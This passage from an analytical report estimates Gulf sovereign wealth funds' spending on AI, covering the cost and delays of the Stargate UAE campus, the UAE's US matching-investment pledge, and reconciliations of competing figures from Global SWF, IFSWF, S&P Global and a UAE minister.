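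Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of that campus. G42's partners on the project are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) gave the cost as $30 billion. The table below applies the same cost per gigawatt to the other stages. The resulting figures are rough guesses, since the cost of early stages often includes roads and power lines that later ones share.

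| Stage | Capacity | Cost at $30 billion a gigawatt | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part of Stargate UAE | 0.2 gigawatts | $6 billion | Due to open by the end of 2026 |
| All of Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt | $30 billion | Under construction |
| Whole campus | 5 gigawatts | $150 billion | Plans under revision |

It's hard to say how much of the $30 billion total is Emirati. Because G42 is the builder, it and its lenders will probably pay for most of the construction, and American tenants will pay them back through rent. But Reuters didn't report how the partners divide the cost, or whether the total includes the chips, which are usually the most expensive part of an AI data centre. G42 may also borrow heavily. If lenders provided 70%, the proportion that the AI Infrastructure Partnership plans for, the owners would need to provide $9 billion. Microsoft would indirectly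 bear a small part of G42's share because it owns part of G42.

By mid-November, no part of the campus was publicly known to be operating. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the first 200 megawatts as expected in 2026. Three weeks later, a press release carried by IT Business Net, *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), used the phrase "supposed to be live this year". The start date could still hold, but very little time remains.

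The delay risk comes partly from the war with Iran. After the US and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. The attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. State-backed companies took measures to protect their workers at the height of the fighting but still kept building, according to a report in Arabic, الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Leber and colleagues also pointed to satellite evidence of progress.

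The larger campus is more doubtful. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the 5-gigawatt plan, and four of them expected data centres spread across the country instead of a single site. Officials were considering air defences and underground buildings, which would presumably raise the cost, but Reuters couldn't establish by how much. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. Both accounts could be true if G42 meant the first phase, which Reuters' sources also expected to go ahead, with some changes to protect it.

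Electricity is another constraint. At full capacity, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Including $150 billion, or any other figure for the full campus, in a table of UAE investment would be unwise because only the first gigawatt has a reported price and a building site.

### The promise to invest in the US as well

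The May 2025 agreement also ties the UAE's access to chips to its spending in America. When the US loosened its export controls in July 2026, the UAE reaffirmed a promise to make "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The bureau, which runs US export controls, didn't give an amount or a deadline, or say how it would measure a match. Reuters described the promise more narrowly, as an agreement to invest in Stargate's American data centres. MGX has apparently paid nothing into Stargate, so if Reuters' version is right, the UAE may still have much of its promise to fulfil.

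Under the broader wording, the UAE could meet its promise with deals it wanted to make anyway. For example, MGX's purchase of part of Aligned Data Centers put billions of dollars into American data centres ten days after the UAE repeated its promise, but MGX had agreed to the deal nine months earlier. If that purchase counts towards the match, adding "matching investments" to a list of MGX's American deals would count the same money twice.

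## How much did Gulf sovereign investors spend on AI in 2024 and 2025?

Gulf sovereign wealth funds spent roughly $7 billion to $13 billion on stakes in AI companies in 2025, based on figures from the data firm Global SWF (2026). Data centres might add about $4 billion. Press reports often give much larger numbers, such as $66 billion for 2025 or the UAE government's $148 billion. The $66 billion figure covers investors worldwide and includes a lot of telecoms equipment, while the $148 billion is too large to be spending by the UAE's sovereign funds alone.

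### The competing estimates

Most press figures come from the annual report that Global SWF published on 1 January 2026, which covers state-owned investors worldwide, including Canadian pension funds as well as Gulf sovereign wealth funds. These investors put $66 billion into "artificial intelligence and digitalisation" in 2025, according to Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI as assets hit $15 trillion*. But in its own summary of the report, Global SWF gave only $21 billion for AI over six years. Gulf funds invested $13.4 billion of that, according to The Times Kuwait's *Kuwait invests $9bn in AI and digital sectors as sovereign fund tops $1 trillion*.

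Global SWF uses public data and official reports, according to a Reuters story carried by WKZO, so it could easily miss some of MGX's undisclosed purchases.

*Concentration and Convergence* (2026), from the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF), a membership body, covers only direct investments that funds have disclosed. S&P Global's *Sovereign wealth fund private market deals soar, pension fund activity slows* (2026) instead adds up the full value of every deal in which a sovereign wealth fund took part. The UAE's $148 billion figure is a claim by its AI minister, Omar Al Olama, reported in Semafor's *UAE touts $148B investment in AI* (2025).

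| Estimate | Amount | Period | Whose money | What it covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global SWF, AI and digitalisation | $66 billion | 2025, according to the press | State-owned investors worldwide | AI, data centres, cables, telecom towers, space | Public data and official reports |
| Global SWF, the same field a year earlier | $27.7 billion | 2024 | Sovereign investors worldwide | The same | The same |
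| Global SWF, AI only | $21.2 billion, of which the Gulf $13.4 billion | 2020–2025 | State-owned investors worldwide | AI companies | The same |
| IFSWF | $14.7 billion, then $18.3 billion | 2024, then 2025 | Sovereign wealth funds worldwide | Digital companies, data centres, hardware and their power supply | Disclosed direct deals |
| S&P Global | $22.3 billion, then $126.2 billion | 2024, then 2025 to mid-December | Everyone in a deal that includes a sovereign wealth fund | All technology, media and telecoms | Headline totals of deals |
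| UAE government | $148 billion | January 2024 to November 2025 | Unclear | AI at home and abroad | A minister's statement |

S&P Global's figure is the least useful for estimating AI spending. The largest deal in its data was the $55.2 billion buyout of Electronic Arts, a video game maker, which presumably accounts for much of the jump in technology and media deals. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) paid or promised only $28.8 billion of the price, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi PIF Tops List of Sovereign Funds Worldwide in 2025*.

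### Why one report gives both $66 billion and $21 billion

The two figures use different definitions. Global SWF divides digitalisation into digital infrastructure (fibre-optic cables, telecom towers and space companies), data centres and AI, according to a Khaleej Times article on GulfBase (2026). In 2025, data centres received $11.4 billion and AI, which Global SWF files under private equity, received $15.2 billion. AI in this narrow sense therefore received less than a quarter of the $66 billion, and 2025 accounts for most of its six-year total of $21.2 billion.

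Even with these definitions, the $66 billion looks too high for a single year. Subtracting AI and data centres leaves $39.4 billion for cables, towers and space. GulfBase described that segment as slightly down on an exceptional 2024, so it should have been larger the year before. But all the segments together came to $27.7 billion in 2024, according to Hit 96.7's *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala overtakes Saudi Arabia's PIF as world's top wealth fund*. If the two years cover the same investors, cables, towers and space can't have exceeded $27.7 billion in 2025, so the total can't have exceeded about $54 billion. The press may have reported a total for several years as the total for one.

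The AI-only figures fit together better, and we can use them to estimate the Gulf's spending in 2025:

- Worldwide, AI companies received $21.2 billion in 2020–2025 and $15.2 billion in 2025, so they received $6 billion in the five years before.
- The Gulf funds spent $13.4 billion over the six years. If they had supplied all of the earlier $6 billion, they would have spent $7.4 billion in 2025.
- If they had supplied none of it, they would have spent the whole $13.4 billion in 2025.

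If Global SWF's data are complete, the true figure should be between $7.4 billion and $13.4 billion. The same range applies to 2024 and 2025 combined. Undisclosed payments by MGX could make the true figure higher.

There is no equally good estimate for the Gulf's wider digital spending in 2024. Gulf funds supplied 39% of such investment over the six years, and 39% of the $27.7 billion would be about $11 billion. This is a rough guess, because the Gulf's share may vary a lot from year to year.

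A much larger figure for 2025 covers all spending by the seven big Gulf funds, not just AI. Global SWF put it at $119 billion and Gulf News at $126 billion. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because both sources describe the amount as 43% of all state-owned investment, and 43% of Global SWF's $278 billion total is $119.5 billion.

### Should data centres count as AI?

IFSWF makes a good case for a broad definition. Developers of AI models spend much of what they raise on computing power, so money that a fund records as a software investment pays for chips, buildings and electricity. Anthropic reports modest capital spending because it buys computing power from Amazon and Google, which record the data centres on their own books. A count that included a stake in Anthropic but left out the data centres it depends on would miss most of what AI physically needs.

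This argument has no obvious limit, because data centres need power stations and power stations need gas pipelines. IFSWF itself notes that AI demand now also affects funds' holdings in energy, property and infrastructure. By that standard, a large part of any Gulf fund's portfolio could count as AI.

Sovereign wealth funds put $11.4 billion into data centres, hardware and related power in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, and $8.5 billion in 2025, according to IFSWF data. The mix may have shifted towards AI since 2021, but funds were clearly willing to buy these assets before the AI boom. Data centres also received only $5.4 billion of the $9.4 billion that funds invested in digital infrastructure in 2024, according to IFSWF's *Steering a Steady Course*.

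A sensible compromise is to count AI companies and data centres but leave out cables, towers and satellites. By Global SWF's figures, that comes to $26.6 billion worldwide in 2025. If the Gulf supplied 39% of the data-centre money, its share of that money would be $4.4 billion, bringing its total for AI companies and data centres to about $12 billion to $18 billion. Even this count overstates AI spending, because some of those data centres will be used for other work, such as storing photographs and running payroll software.

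All these counts leave out most shares bought on the stock market. A fund with a large holding in Nvidia has plenty of exposure to AI, but IFSWF can't observe such holdings. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority manages about $1.2 trillion, so even 1% in listed AI companies would be worth $12 billion.

### Spending by each fund

The table below combines press reports of Global SWF's figures, mainly from EnterpriseAM, including *PIF takes the sovereign investor crown* for the Saudi fund. A dash means these reports gave no figure.

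| Fund | Spending on everything, 2025 | AI and other digital assets | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIF (Saudi Arabia) | $36.2 billion | $8.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | $32.7 billion | $12.9 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Qatar Investment Authority | $16.6 billion | $4 billion | – |
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority | $12.9 billion | – | $1.2 billion |
| ADQ (Abu Dhabi) | $10.9 billion | – | $1 billion |
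| Kuwait Investment Authority | $6.5 billion | $6 billion | $3 billion |

The seventh fund, the Investment Corporation of Dubai, probably spent about $3 billion on everything, the amount needed to reach $119 billion.

Gulf News assigned the digital figures for Mubadala, Kuwait and Qatar to 2025. They add up to $22.9 billion, or 35% of the $66 billion. But at least some of the figures in that column must cover several years. PIF spent $36.2 billion in 2025, including $28.8 billion on Electronic Arts. The remaining $7.4 billion is less than the $8.3 billion it supposedly spent on digital assets. Kuwait's $6 billion would be 92% of its fund's 2025 spending, and The Times Kuwait gives it as a five-year figure.

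The same newspaper adds Kuwait's $3 billion for AI to the $6 billion and reports a total of $9 billion. That total may count the AI money twice, because the AI figures for Mubadala and PIF are part of their digital figures. The $6 billion figure is safer.

Mubadala's figures very probably include MGX. *Mubadala emerges as top global sovereign investor in 2024* (Singh, 2025) quoted Global SWF's previous annual report, which listed MGX among Mubadala's subsidiaries and gave one total for the whole group. Adding MGX's deals to Mubadala's $12.9 billion would therefore count them twice. Aletihad (2026) reported that Mubadala also put more of its own money into MGX in 2025, and including both that transfer and MGX's purchases in a total would count money twice.

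The $4.9 billion for AI seems low if it does include MGX, which has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The counts may be missing some investments. Mubadala reported investing nearly $40 billion in 2025, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala soars after dealmaking spree* (2026), about $7 billion more than Global SWF found. But EnterpriseAM's examples of Mubadala's AI spending suggest that the AI figure may instead be too high, because they include a $1.4 billion funding round for Crusoe, the data-centre developer, in which Mubadala was only one of the investors.

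Qatar's fund joined xAI's funding round in December 2024 and Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025, but the amounts it invested don't seem to be public. The AI figures for the other funds add up to $10.4 billion. All seven funds spent $13.4 billion over six years, so Qatar can't have spent more than about $3 billion of that on AI companies.

Saudi Arabia's recorded AI spending is small compared with its plans, which run mostly through Humain, an AI company that PIF backs. Humain aims to have 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030, according to IFSWF. Meeting that target would cost $57 billion at the $30 billion a gigawatt estimated for Stargate UAE. Humain's largest known investment in another AI company came in February 2026, when it put $3 billion into xAI's $20 billion round, according to *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026). That was ten times the amount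 Global SWF recorded for PIF's AI investments.

### The UAE's $148 billion

In November 2025, Al Olama put the UAE's AI investment since the start of 2024 at AED 543 billion, or $148 billion. Semafor described this as money that the country had "poured" into AI at home and abroad, and named two parts of it:

| Part | Dirhams | Dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stargate data center project" | AED 100 billion | $27 billion | 18% |
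| Overseas investments | AED 180 billion | $49 billion | 33% |
| Unexplained | AED 263 billion | $72 billion | 48% |

This Stargate is almost certainly the one in Abu Dhabi. MGX reportedly promised the American venture at most $7 billion, far less than AED 100 billion (about $27 billion). In January 2026 the same minister put the cost of Stargate UAE at more than $30 billion (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). The AED 100 billion therefore looks like the planned cost of the whole project rather than the UAE's spending on it so far.

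The overseas part also seems too large to be actual spending. By Global SWF's count, all seven Gulf funds put $41.9 billion into digital assets worldwide over six years, so the UAE alone is unlikely to have spent $49 billion abroad in under two years. Large pledges could account for the difference. For example, the UAE has agreed with France on a 1-gigawatt data centre, which would cost about $30 billion at Stargate UAE's price.

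Some of the unexplained $72 billion may be spending by foreign companies. Middle East Online's *UAE leads in AI infrastructure, eyes $100 billion investment wave* mentions projects by Microsoft and the American investment firm KKR alongside the AED 543 billion. If the minister included the $15.2 billion that Microsoft is spending from its own funds, that amount would explain about a fifth of the gap.

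That article also describes the whole AED 543 billion as domestic investment, as does Al Jundi's *UAE marks 2025 with strategic AI transformation, infrastructure leadership*. Semafor's report, which is closer to the minister's statement, contradicts this by giving a specific amount for overseas investment. The two later articles share almost the same wording, so they probably have a common source and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

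The minister's $148 billion is also more than the UAE's main funds seem to have spent on investments of every kind. In 2025, Global SWF's figures for the Abu Dhabi and Dubai funds add up to about $60 billion. In 2024, the Abu Dhabi, Qatari and Saudi funds spent $82 billion, including $19.9 billion by Saudi Arabia's PIF, which leaves $62 billion for Abu Dhabi and Qatar together. So the UAE's main funds spent roughly $120 billion at most over the two years, and that includes hospitals, property and other investments besides AI. Global SWF may have missed some deals, but it would have to have missed a great many for $148 billion to be sovereign spending on AI. The minister's total very probably includes plans, borrowed money or other companies' investments, and perhaps all three.

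### Spending in 2026

The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, doesn't seem to have reduced the Gulf funds' dealmaking. From March to May, five large funds from Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar spent almost $26 billion, as Hancock (2026) noted in *The U.S. and Europe feared the Iran conflict would curtail the Gulf's appetite*. Only Qatar's fund slowed down, by about $2 billion a quarter.

Gulf funds committed $53.9 billion in 108 deals in the first half of 2026, according to Global SWF's *2026 GSR Scoreboard* (2026). Technology was the most popular sector because of AI, but the summary gave no amount for technology. Global SWF called the half-year "a historical record", which could refer to the number of deals or to the amount committed in a first half. It was not the largest amount for any six-month period, because the 2025 total of $119 billion means that at least one half of that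 year exceeded $59 billion. Without the Electronic Arts deal, the 2025 total was about $90 billion, or an average of $45 billion per half, so the funds spent faster in the first half of 2026 than they did on average in 2025 excluding that deal.

The pace seems to have continued into the autumn. In October, *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* (Martin, 2026) described 2026 as likely to be one of the funds' most active years ever. In November, the Kuwaiti newspaper Al-Anba reported in *29 26 مليار دولار استثمارات الخليج بالتكنولوجيا* (2026) that the funds' investment in global technology and digital infrastructure had increased over the first ten months of the year. It printed the amount as "29 26" billion dollars, which is presumably missing a decimal point and could mean $29.26 billion or $26.29 billion. Even the lower figure is more than 60% of Global SWF's total for Gulf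 digital investment in the previous six years, although the newspaper's definition may be wider.

Saudi Arabia is the main reason for caution about future years. PIF now holds about 80% of its portfolio at home, and the five-year strategy it launched in April concentrates on six areas, including tourism, manufacturing and clean energy. AI isn't among them, according to Hancock's list, though PIF can still invest in it through Humain.

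These figures also count purchases without subtracting sales. If a fund bought $1 billion of shares in an AI start-up and sold $2 billion of listed American technology shares in the same month, it would be counted as investing $1 billion, even though it had reduced its overall exposure to technology.
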